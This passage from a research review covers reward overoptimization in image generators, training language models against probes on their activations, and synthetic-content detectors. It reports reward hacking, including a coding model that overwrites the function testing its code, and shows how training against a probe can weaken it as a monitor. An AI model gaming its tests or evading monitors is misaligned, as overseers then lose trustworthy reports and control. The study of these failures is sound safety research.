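| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

The critic helped the JiT generators most, reducing the held-out ratio by 29% to 41%. For the two larger pMF generators, which started with lower ratios, the reduction was only 6% to 7%. Of the four critic loss weights tested on JiT-B, the one used for the JiT generators gave the best held-out result, so JiT-B's improvement may be slightly overstated, but JiT-L and JiT-H improved even more with the same weight. Gao and colleagues report no human study, and their evidence that the images look better consists of selected examples.

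Freezing the extra copy of Inception tests whether the critic's learning matters. With the copy frozen, JiT-B's held-out ratio rose to 8.71 instead of falling to 6.03, and its FID worsened to 1.62. This shows that the gain comes from retraining the copy, not just from including it. The result does not rule out a benefit from adding other frozen networks, because this one duplicated a network already in the loss. Adding different networks did help in experiments by Yang and colleagues, where the held-out CLIP ratio fell from 21.07 with Inception alone to 13.75 with SigLIP2 added and 9.81 with MAE as well. Nobody has yet compared the critic with a fourth, different frozen network using the same amount of compute. Frozen networks are simpler to use and cannot inflate their features, but throughout training the generator can exploit any error they all share.

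A critic that learns during training is not necessarily better either. JiT-B's held-out ratio rose to 8.90 when Gao and colleagues used a conventional discriminator that scores small patches of an image. Much of the benefit of their own critic depends on features that Inception had already learned, since the ratio was 7.63 when they started that critic from random weights.

### When to stop training

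If training on a loss helps at first and hurts later, the simplest remedy is to stop early, but the number of steps is a poor guide to when. JiT-B's CLIP ratio was getting worse between 50,000 and 75,000 steps. Separate runs of the smallest pMF, also trained on Inception alone, show no such reversal, with a six-network ratio of 10.81 after 62,500 steps and 10.66 after 125,000. The pMF runs used a learning rate ten times lower, so they may not have optimized the loss as far.

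A held-out network can provide a better signal, since training can stop when its distance begins to rise. Choosing among a few saved versions also optimizes against that network far less than millions of gradient updates would. But held-out networks can disagree. When Yang and colleagues converted JiT-L to one step using Inception alone, its MAE ratio nearly doubled compared with the 200-evaluation original, from 8.07 to 15.28. Its CLIP ratio improved slightly, from 25.82 to 25.29, so monitoring only CLIP would have given no reason to stop.

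Results can worsen late in training for reasons other than Fréchet hacking. Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B on the three frozen networks for longer, to match AdvFD's computing time. The held-out ratio worsened slightly, from 8.45 to 8.63, but FID, which uses Inception, one of the three networks, worsened much more, from 1.00 to 1.71. Exploiting Inception's errors would have lowered FID, so the longer run probably had some other problem, such as unstable training. Comparing optimized and held-out distances helps distinguish hacking, which widens the gap between them, from a general failure, which tends to worsen both.

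## Training image generators on a fixed model's reward

Developers usually train a generator to follow prompts better or produce pictures that people like by using a reward that, unlike FID, scores one image at a time. This training can destroy variety as well as realism.

### How reward models score an image

The simplest reward models score an image's appearance without using the prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a linear function of an image's CLIP features, fitted to 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images were mostly artwork. When they trained a generator to increase this predictor's score, its pictures of animals changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings.

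Preference models are trained on people's choices between two images for the same prompt, and learn to score the chosen image higher. HPSv2 and PickScore, which Clark and colleagues used as rewards, are CLIP models fine-tuned on such choices. HPSv2's data cover images from many generators, while PickScore's come from a web app where users rated images they had generated. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* reports that, on two collections of human choices, plain CLIP picked the preferred image 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, and two newer models about 88%.

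Other rewards depend on whether the image matches the prompt. An object detector can look for the requested objects, and text-recognition software can read any lettering. A vision-language model can describe the image for comparison with the prompt, as in Black and colleagues' animal-counting run.

### Two ways to train on a reward

Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, differentiates through the reward and the sampler together. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, $c$ for the prompt and $x_T$ for the starting noise, each training step moves the weights along

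$$\nabla_\theta\, r\big(\mathrm{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c\big).$$

The chain rule carries the gradient from the score to the pixels, back through the denoising steps, and into the generator's weights. Stable Diffusion 1.4 used 50 steps here, and gradients carried through all of them tended to explode. The original generator averaged 0.270 on HPSv2's benchmark. DRaFT raised that to 0.303 when the gradient passed through all 50 steps, and to 0.347 when it passed through only the last one. Training through only the last step still changed whole compositions, because the generator uses the same weights at every sampling step.

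DDPO, the reinforcement learning method of Black and colleagues, needs only the score of the finished image $x_0$. It moves the weights along an estimate of

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \Big].$$

Each denoising step draws from a normal distribution, so its log-probability is easy to compute and differentiate. In practice the method subtracts the prompt's average reward, so it also makes the choices behind below-average images less likely. The method learns by trial and error, so the generator must sometimes succeed. The original model never produced an image of "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues think it learned to only because training on other prompts carried over.

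Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised the aesthetic predictor's score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The 2025 survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* reports that gradient methods often reach better final performance too.

### Early collapses

When Clark and colleagues trained an image generator on the aesthetic predictor's score, its images improved at first and then became nearly identical. Randomly switching off 95% of the predictor's units during training did not prevent this. Rewarding differences between images increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylized. Training on plain CLIP similarity raised the score, but the images eventually deteriorated.

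Much of the improvement was also specific to the reward used. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.084, while training on PickScore raised it by only 0.018, even though both rewards started from the same CLIP model.

DDPO's collapse into noise and its misspelled animal counts show that failures also occur when the optimizer sees only the reward model's scores. In another run, Black and colleagues trained on the preference model ImageReward and used the held-out aesthetic predictor to detect such failures. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 reward queries. Newer systems still have such problems, and *PAST* (2026) lists structural distortions, lost detail and uniform patterns among the results of training too hard on one reward.

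### Why true quality rises and then falls

Tracking true quality throughout a training run would require many human ratings. In their study of language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on its labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold score as the language model moved away from its starting point.

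The gold score rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula they fitted for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score, KL is the divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a different formula. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero when $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak. Since KL is $d^2$, the divergence is then about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If $\alpha/\beta$ were 3, the gold score would peak at about 55 nats and return to its starting value at about 403.

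A short calculation shows where the square root could come from and why the curve can turn. Suppose optimization multiplies each output's original probability by $\exp(\lambda s)$ and rescales, as at the KL-penalized optimum, so that a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimization. The average true quality $V$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[V] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(V, s),$$

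where the covariance is taken over the outputs the model currently produces. At first, the gain is about $\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,s)$ and the KL divergence about $\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s)/2$, so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. Quality keeps rising as long as better outputs tend to score higher. After optimization has removed the obviously bad outputs, the remaining differences in score may come mostly from flaws that the proxy favours. The covariance is then negative, and further optimization lowers quality.

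*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as best-of-$n$ selection grows stronger. This point can be a maximum or a minimum, so true reward could also fall first and rise later.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but the gold score did not measurably improve. Larger language models started out better and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at a similar divergence.

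The 2024 paper found that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model, with quality judged by GPT-4. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) extends the analysis to the amount of preference data, for which the 2022 study had found no clean rule. All these curves describe text and use a model to measure quality. Studies of image generators have mostly used other reward models as held-out detectors.

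### Artifacts that the rewards miss

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens instead of by diffusion. Their rewards were HPS; the object detector Grounding DINO; ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether the image fits the prompt; and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. Runs lasted about 3,000 steps, though the metrics for the HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

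Each reward mainly improved the metrics that resembled it. Training on HPS produced images that had oversaturated colours and matched the prompt less closely, while training on Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. The same structural errors appeared with every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

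To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images in which one image had such artifacts and the other did not. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, little better than guessing, and the aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. If a reward does not penalize artifacts, they can spread during training when they accompany something that raises the score, even if the artifacts themselves do not raise it.

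Their remedy, ArtifactReward, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic search improved the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. The final version scored the clean image higher in 80% of the pairs. The next table gives GPT-4o's realism ratings for images from two sizes of Janus-Pro, with and without ArtifactReward in the training. T2I-R1 is an existing method that combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a question-answering model.

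| Training reward | Small model | Small, with ArtifactReward | Large model | Large, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case but usually lowered the aesthetic score, which fell from 0.612 to 0.547 for the small model trained on HPS. The table only partly supports the claim that the original rewards made images less realistic. All of them improved the small model's realism despite the artifacts, and only HPS and Grounding DINO, each used alone, reduced the large model's realism. These ratings come from GPT-4o, so they may not match what people would prefer.

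### Limiting the distance from the original generator

A KL penalty needs no knowledge of the reward's errors, but it also slows useful learning. *GARDO* measures this cost by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 to write legible text. Without a penalty, the generator wrote the requested words on noisy images with blurry backgrounds. HPSv3, a preference model that played no part in the training, shows the decline:

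| Training on text legibility | Steps | Legibility | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 600 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Penalty on every image | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

GARDO applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image outscores on legibility, then subtracts the average share it outscores on two other rewards, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on legibility but an average of only 20% on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.75. Penalizing the most suspicious 10% or so was enough to preserve most of the quality.

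The penalty measures distance from a reference model, which the method periodically replaces with the current generator. This keeps the penalty from stopping progress, but removes the limit on how far the generator can eventually move from the original. A third component gives good images more weight if their features are far from those of other images for the same prompt. The diversity column uses the same kind of feature distance, so it is not an independent test of that component.

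In a second task, which rewarded correct object counts, colours and positions, the ordinary penalty reduced the task score from 0.94 to 0.81. GARDO's selective penalty gave a better task score, 0.95, but somewhat lower general quality. Its HPSv3 score was 9.27, compared with 9.70 for the original generator and 10.17 with the ordinary penalty. In a counting task with up to nine objects in training, the generator trained with GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% without a penalty and 9% with a strong one. A strong penalty can therefore prevent real improvement on something the original generator almost never does.

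Some of the damage came from how the training algorithm normalizes rewards. It generates a group of images for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Two images with rewards of 0.900 and 0.901 therefore produce as strong a training signal as two with 0.1 and 0.9. Leaving out the division raised the HPSv3 score from 8.11 to 8.32 in the unpenalized legibility run and barely changed legibility.

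Clark and colleagues kept the model near the original by training a small set of additional weights and then multiplying them by a number below 1. When they trained on HPSv2 and evaluated on PickScore, this worked better than a KL penalty or early stopping. It also requires only one training run, whereas each penalty strength they tested needed its own.

### Combining several rewards

A second reward might help because it can penalize changes that the first one favours. In the *Pareto-Guided* paper, 400 steps of training on CLIP alone raised the CLIP score by 7.3% but lowered the HPS score by 2.8% and a stronger preference model's score by 4.4%.

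Combining rewards requires choosing their weights, and the best possible scores differ between prompts. The paper's method generates candidate images for each prompt and uses as targets the ones that no other candidate matches or beats on every reward. GPT-4o also checks for early signs of collapse. If it finds them, the system drops the weak reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. Of the resulting images, 48.0% improved on both of two rewards, but only 17.1% improved on all four. If each reward had an independent 50% chance of improving, the figures would be 25% and 6.25%. The method won nearly 80% of comparisons in a human evaluation, but it requires running several reward models, generating candidates and monitoring the training.

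Adding rewards can also slow improvement on the main task. When GARDO gave legibility a weight of 80% and divided the rest between the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, legibility improved much more slowly. Hong and colleagues' artifacts also show that combining rewards cannot correct an error that all the rewards share.

### Smoothing the reward

Robust classifiers give more useful gradients, but retraining a preference model to be robust would require a larger model and more labels. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, instead keep the reward model as it is and replace its score with the lowest score nearby:

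$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| < \rho} r(x+\delta) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right).$$

An image now gets a high reward only if its score stays high under a small change chosen to lower it, so narrow peaks in the reward count for less. The full method also applies a similar worst-case change to the generator's weights.

One study gives modest evidence that ordinary training exploits the reward. It trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with several gradient methods. The largest decline on another reward came from AlignProp, which carries gradients back through a random number of denoising steps. On the HPSv2 test prompts, AlignProp raised the HPSv2 reward from 23.57 to 24.93 while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21. But ImageReward, which was also held out of training, rose from −0.069 to 0.032.

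With smoothing, PickScore rose to 21.53 and ImageReward to 0.528. The trained reward also rose much further, to 32.02. If smoothing had only prevented exploitation, the trained reward should have stayed the same or fallen. Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from better optimization, perhaps because AlignProp often carries gradients through many steps, and Clark and colleagues saw gradients explode when they did this.

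Kim and Sim also tracked the reward's sharpness, meaning how much a small worst-case change lowers it. Over a training run, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. Many quantities change steadily during training, so these correlations do not show that sharpness caused the decline. A study with 17 human evaluators supported the method, but Kim and Sim describe the study as too small to be conclusive. Smoothing adds computation because each update needs extra gradients to find the worst-case changes.

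### Updating the reward

ArtifactReward, GARDO and smoothing all leave the reward model unchanged during a run, so a longer search could still find errors they do not cover. Retraining the reward model on the generator's latest images would target those errors. An adaptive critic can do this automatically, but a preference model needs new human judgments each time. Dandapanthula and colleagues' results on text make retraining a promising but expensive option for images.

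### Does score access avoid the problem?

An image generator can learn to exploit a reward from its scores alone. Reinforcement learning that never used the reward's gradient produced both the misspelled animal counts and the noisy images with legible words.

Gradient-based optimization can avoid producing static if it adjusts a generator's weights instead of pixels. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would classify its pictures of mice as cats, and the generator produced mice with cat-like textures. These pictures exploit the classifier's reliance on texture, but a viewer can see and understand the change, unlike the grain that results from gradient ascent on pixels with similar networks.

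There is also a theoretical reason to expect similar results from both kinds of access. If DRaFT used the full gradient and the same sampler as DDPO, both methods would estimate the gradient of the generator's average reward and, with enough samples, move the weights in the same direction. DDPO's estimate is much noisier, which slows the search and may hide some errors for longer than others. A pattern that changes thousands of pixels slightly is unlikely to stand out among the 256 images that DDPO samples per round, whereas an image containing a written number can earn a noticeably higher reward at once.

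Giving the optimizer only the reward model's scores, without its gradients, therefore probably delays exploitation of the model's errors and changes which ones the optimizer finds first. Clark and colleagues' comparison with DDPO measured how quickly the reward rose, so it does not show whether training on scores alone gives better images at the same reward.

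## Training language models on features read from a frozen copy

Rewards for image generators usually come from a separate model that evaluates the finished image. A reward for a language model can instead come from the model's own activations, which often contain information about a text that the model doesn't use in its answers. But training could then change the activations without improving the text. Prasad and colleagues avoid this in Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR) by reading the activations of a frozen copy of the model. They used the method to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact.

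### Four probes trained on checked claims

The starting model, Gemma-3-12B-IT (12 billion parameters), answered about 21,000 questions chosen to elicit long, factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, picked out the checkable claims and looked each one up twice. If the two checks disagreed, the researchers treated the claim as unresolved. Of almost 5 million claims, 65.5% were supported, 22.9% were not, and the rest were unresolved.

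For each unsupported claim, Gemma then wrote a short continuation that maintained, corrected or retracted it. A retraction only has to name the doubtful part and admit uncertainty, whereas a correction has to supply the right fact. Gemini judged that 69.4% of Gemma's retractions withdrew the right thing but only 14.7% of its corrections fixed the error.

The researchers trained four probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce Gemini's labels:

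- The localization probe marks where each claim begins and ends.
- The classification probe estimates whether a claim is false.
- The correction probe estimates whether a proposed correction succeeds.
- The retraction probe does the same for a retraction.

The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out answers. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

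### One round of training

The model being trained, called the student, first answers a batch of questions. The frozen copy reads the answers, and the localization and classification probes flag claims whose estimated probability of being false is at least 0.7. For each flagged claim, the student writes 32 possible repairs in a separate context, each of which can maintain, correct or retract the claim.

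The original Gemma is prompted to check whether a repair is legible and specific, and the reward multiplies the relevant probe's score by the results of these checks. A vague repair therefore gets no reward, however high the probe's score, and the detailed rules subtract 0.2 points for an illegible one.

Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so the rules scale their reward down to 65% and first subtract an amount $\lambda$ that changes at every step:

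$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.2\,(\hat r - 0.4)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the share of retractions among the well-formed repairs. If 60% are retractions, $\lambda$ rises by 0.04, which lowers the reward for the next retractions. Without some such correction, the student would probably have learned to do little besides retract. After 60 steps, it correctly retracted 50% of the false claims that the probes caught but fixed under 3%, fewer than the 4% that Gemma fixed before training. By step 360, it fixed 17% and correctly retracted 36%.

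Each of the 360 steps used 32,768 repairs. A weak KL penalty kept the student near a reference model. After 192 steps, the researchers replaced the reference model with the current student, much as GARDO does.

### Why the probes read a frozen copy

Let $y$ be a text written by a student with weights $\theta$. A network with weights $\phi$ reads the text and produces activations $f_\phi(y)$, and the probe $q$ turns these into a score. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the gradient of the average score into two parts:

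$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[q(f_\phi(y))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[q(f_\phi(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,q(f_\phi(y))\big]$$

The first term on the right makes high-scoring texts more likely, and the second changes the score of a given text. If a frozen copy reads the text, $\phi$ does not depend on $\theta$ and the second term is zero. If the student reads its own text, $\phi$ equals $\theta$, and the optimizer can raise the score of a false sentence by changing how the student represents it.

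An engineer can also let the student read its own text but leave the second term out of the update. Fel and colleagues point out that this does not freeze the reader. Every update still changes the student's activations, and therefore the scores in the next round, but the optimizer no longer computes those changes to raise the score.

When the features come from a frozen copy, the score is a fixed function of the text, as it is for an ordinary reward model. The student has access only to this score. As with any fixed reward, true quality can still rise and then fall as optimization continues, because the probes can be wrong about the text itself.

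### Where the 58% reduction comes from

On held-out questions, the complete RLFR system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The following averages cover three training runs:

| System | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 |
| Student alone | 15.8 |
| Student with repairs inserted into its answers | 9.6 |
| The same, after allowing for what the repairs fixed and damaged | 7.4 |

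Only the drop from 17.5 to 15.8, about 10 percentage points of the total, comes from the student's unaided answers. The rest requires running the probes while the student writes.

Inserting the repairs contributes another 35 points. When the probes flag a claim, the system adds the student's repair to the answer, and the student continues from there. Later claims are then less likely to build on the error, and having the correction in context may also make them more cautious.

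The last 13 points come from the errors that the repairs resolve. The repairs resolved about 3.1 false claims per answer, but the probes also flagged about 0.9 true claims per answer, and the student changed nearly all of them. Before training, Gemma had left more than a third of such claims unchanged. The reward rules probably explain the difference, since they give credit for corrections and retractions but not for maintaining a claim. This can happen even if the probes judge every repair correctly.

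The 58% reduction includes best-of-32 selection, in which the system finds the most common action among 32 repairs and picks the repair with the highest probe score for that action. Without selection, the reduction is only about one point smaller. Selection helped the untrained Gemma more. Choosing among 256 repairs doubled the share of caught errors it resolved, from 17% to 34%, and the share was still rising at 256. Selecting by Gemma's stated ratings of the same repairs brought the share to only 22%, so its activations contained information about repair quality that those ratings did not reflect.

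Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the total reduction in hallucinations. The untrained Gemma, with the same probes and inserted repairs, already had 31% fewer hallucinations. Supervised training on the data for the two repair probes raised the reduction to 39% in a single run, but did not improve the model's unaided answers.

The student's unaided answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so its improvement did not come from making fewer claims. With repairs inserted, the average fell to about 59, but the share of claims that were false fell from 25% to 16%. The drop in the number of claims therefore explains little of the gain.

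### Costs and weak points of the evidence

Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818, based on 12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 per processor-hour. If Gemini had checked every repair instead, search fees alone would have cost about $344,064, at $35 per thousand requests. This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels needed to train the probes. At the same fee, checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten and grading about 660,000 repairs would cost roughly $58,000. Including the labels therefore reduces the saving for a single run, though later runs can reuse them.

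A more serious weakness is that Gemini also graded the final answers, using the same prompts and tools that had produced the labels. If Gemini accepts a certain kind of plausible but false correction, the probes learn to reward it and the evaluation counts it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but report no error rate. Gemini also judged a blind comparison, choosing the student's unaided answers over the original model's 50.9% of the time, which suggests that their general quality stayed about the same.

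About 3% of answers with inserted repairs broke down. When asked about the real case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the student first corrected a detail about a raid, then wrote that it did not know of any such case. For the rest of the answer, it discussed the case and retracted what it had just written. Training had never included answers containing the student's own repairs, so including them might solve this problem.

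The run was also short. Prasad and colleagues say that further optimization could plausibly lead the student to evade the probes after all.

### Probe accuracy after training

The correction and retraction probes supplied the reward, so they faced the most optimization pressure. After training, the researchers used them to choose among 32 repairs while reading either the frozen copy or the trained student. The chosen repairs resolved 55.5% of the caught errors when the probes read the frozen copy and 55.3% when they read the student. The two detection probes also worked nearly as well after training. At the same threshold of 0.7, they caught 62% of the original model's false claims when reading the original model and 61% of the student's when reading the student.

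The results show that 360 steps of learning to write better repairs left these features largely intact. In their write-up for Goodfire, the company where they did the work, Prasad and colleagues conclude that behaviour was far easier to change than representations. The experiment cannot establish this, because a change in the student's representations could not have raised its reward.

That outcome was not guaranteed, since ordinary training can disturb a probe that plays no part in the reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof. Honesty collapsed in ten of the trained models, which answered "derivable" on at least 80% of the problems where that was false.

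A linear probe fitted before this training still usually ranked derivable and underivable problems correctly (AUROC 0.92 to 0.99), but its scores had shifted. At its original cutoff, it labelled 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable, in line with the models' false answers. In the runs where the models ended up honest, the same probe and cutoff were right 91% to 99.6% of the time.

A probe's failure after training therefore does not prove that the model learned to evade it. Showing that training against the probe caused the failure requires a comparison with similar training that did not use the probe. These results also show that AUROC can be misleading for a monitor in use, because a probe can still rank examples well when their scores no longer reach the threshold for flagging them. The detection probes in RLFR passed the harder test of keeping almost the same catch rate at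 a fixed threshold.

### Probes that read the model being trained

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested two ways of using a probe to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that had received no safety training. In the first, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The researchers used the probe to pick the least and most toxic reply to each comment, then trained the model to prefer the less toxic one using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. The probe scored all the replies before training began, so it was in effect reading a frozen copy of the model.

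The other method applied the probe to the model as the model changed during training. The model learned to imitate toxic comments, as it might when training on unfiltered text, while a penalty discouraged activations that the probe classified as toxic. The gradient passed through the probe into the model's activations. The table compares each method with a version without a probe. The last two columns give AUROC after training.

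| Training | Toxic replies | Probe used in training | Newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |

Before training, about 23% of replies were toxic. DPO with the probe reduced this substantially, and the probe still worked. The penalty had little effect on toxicity but slightly reduced the accuracy of the probe it was based on. New probes recovered that accuracy, so the information was still present along a somewhat different direction.

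The text classifier's apparent advantage in DPO is hard to interpret because the same classifier measured the toxicity of the final replies. Each condition also had only one run and 100 test comments, so a difference of three percentage points is three replies.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives a clearer example of what can go wrong when the gradient passes through a probe. One experiment began with a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. The loss pushed the activations of its answers out of the region that a probe classified as harmful. When the probe's weights stayed fixed, the activations crossed the boundary but much of the harmful behaviour remained. (The probe was frozen in this experiment, but the network that it read was not.)

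The researchers then retrained the probe after every update to the model, running the same labelled texts through the updated model so that the probe could follow the feature as its representation changed. Harmfulness now fell sharply, while scores on general benchmarks stayed close to their original levels. A new probe could still detect harmfulness about as accurately as before training. Unlike an adaptive critic, the retrained probe was not trained on the model's latest outputs, so it could follow changes in representation but might miss new kinds of text that misled it.

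The trained models rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them instead. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" is an especially delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The probe did not constrain how the model became harmless, so optimization could produce a harmless answer that few people would have asked for.

Fel and colleagues used the same task to compare retrained probes with a reward from a frozen copy. Their probe was the direction between the average activations of harmful and harmless examples. At the same level of general ability, the model trained on the frozen copy's reward was less harmful than the one trained with retrained probes, and probes remained more accurate on it. This is the most direct evidence for using a frozen copy, although the choice of probe may explain some of the advantage.

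Training a model against a probe that detects reward hacking can reduce the hacking but make the probe a worse monitor. Fel and colleagues suppressed reward hacking in reinforcement learning with a probe, but the probe became much less accurate when gradients passed through its score. A new linear probe restored detection. When no gradient passed through the original probe, it stayed largely reliable across their experiments.

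On a benchmark of coding problems, even an imperfect probe could suppress reward hacking. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to overwrite the function that tested its code, and without a countermeasure it cheated on about 79% of problems. Subtracting reward whenever a probe flagged a solution reduced cheating to almost zero in all three runs, even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. Discarding the flagged solutions was less reliable, and the model learned to cheat in one of three runs. In the runs where the model learned to cheat despite a probe or a language-model judge, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. These runs were too few to show that the model had learned to evade the monitors.

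### What "the probe still works" can mean

Fel and colleagues distinguish five tests of whether a feature remains detectable: reusing the original probe, fitting a new linear probe at the same layer, fitting a nonlinear probe at that layer, looking at another layer, and having a different model examine the input or output. The distinction matters because one test can miss a feature that another detects.

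They show this with an image classifier that should recognize birds without relying on the background. During training, they applied LEACE, which removes linearly readable information, to the background feature at one layer. Linear probes could then barely detect the background at that layer. The original probe's AUROC dropped to 0.44, and a new one reached only 0.59. But a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. The average activations for land and water backgrounds had become equal, but the patterns of variation around those averages still differed.

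In the language-model experiments, training a new linear probe usually restored detection. This helps less if a developer lacks fresh labelled examples of the behaviour. A monitor that needs retraining may also miss cases until someone notices the problem. These mostly favourable results come from training that rewarded better behaviour, but models rewarded directly for escaping a probe have learned to do so.

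### What a frozen copy rules out and leaves possible

With a frozen copy, any increase in reward must come from a change in the text, but the text can still exploit the copy's errors. A correction with an invented but plausible date could earn a high reward if the original Gemma has not learned the real date, since its activations may not reveal the error. The student generates 32 repairs for every flagged claim and repeats this over hundreds of steps, so it has many chances to find such cases. The checks for legibility and specificity would not catch them, because an invented date is both legible and specific.

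The student's activations can change during training even though the copy is frozen. A developer who wants to run the probes on the student after training has to test them on the student, as Prasad and colleagues did, and test them again after any further training.

Reading features from a frozen copy also loses information. Training on activations is appealing partly because they might reveal something the text conceals, such as a model stating what it represents as false. A frozen copy receives only the text, so it gives an honest mistake and a deliberate lie the same score if the wording and context are identical. A probe on the student might tell them apart, but using that probe for training brings back the incentive to change the activations.

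## Detectors of synthetic images and text in use

Prasad and colleagues controlled both the probes and the model they were training. Detectors of synthetic images and text have to classify the output of generators that keep changing, and some people want that output to pass as genuine. Institutions already act on the results. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS screened one of its tracks with a commercial detector and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the track's total, without review, as Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) report in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*.

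### What the detectors measure

Most image detectors look for statistical traces that generators leave in fine detail. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a detector of this kind called MAFDNet. Its fixed filters suppress the scene and expose texture and colour differences, and a second branch measures how the image's energy is spread over frequencies. Other detectors train a small classifier on the features of a frozen network such as CLIP.

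*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) describes two families of text detectors. Perplexity-based detectors, such as Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, measure how predictable the words are to a language model, because models tend to write what other models find likely. Trained classifiers learn from examples of human and machine writing. One of these is Pangram, a commercial detector made by the company where Masrour and colleagues work. Both kinds respond to properties that machine text tended to have when the detector was built, rather than to direct evidence of who wrote the text.

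A detector flags an item as generated when its score passes a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items it flags, and recall is the share of generated items it flags. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two classes, so a detector that labels every image real scores 50%. Even a low false-positive rate can matter when most items are genuine. If 500 of 10,000 submissions are machine-written, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 450 of them and 95 human-written ones, so about one flag in six is wrong.

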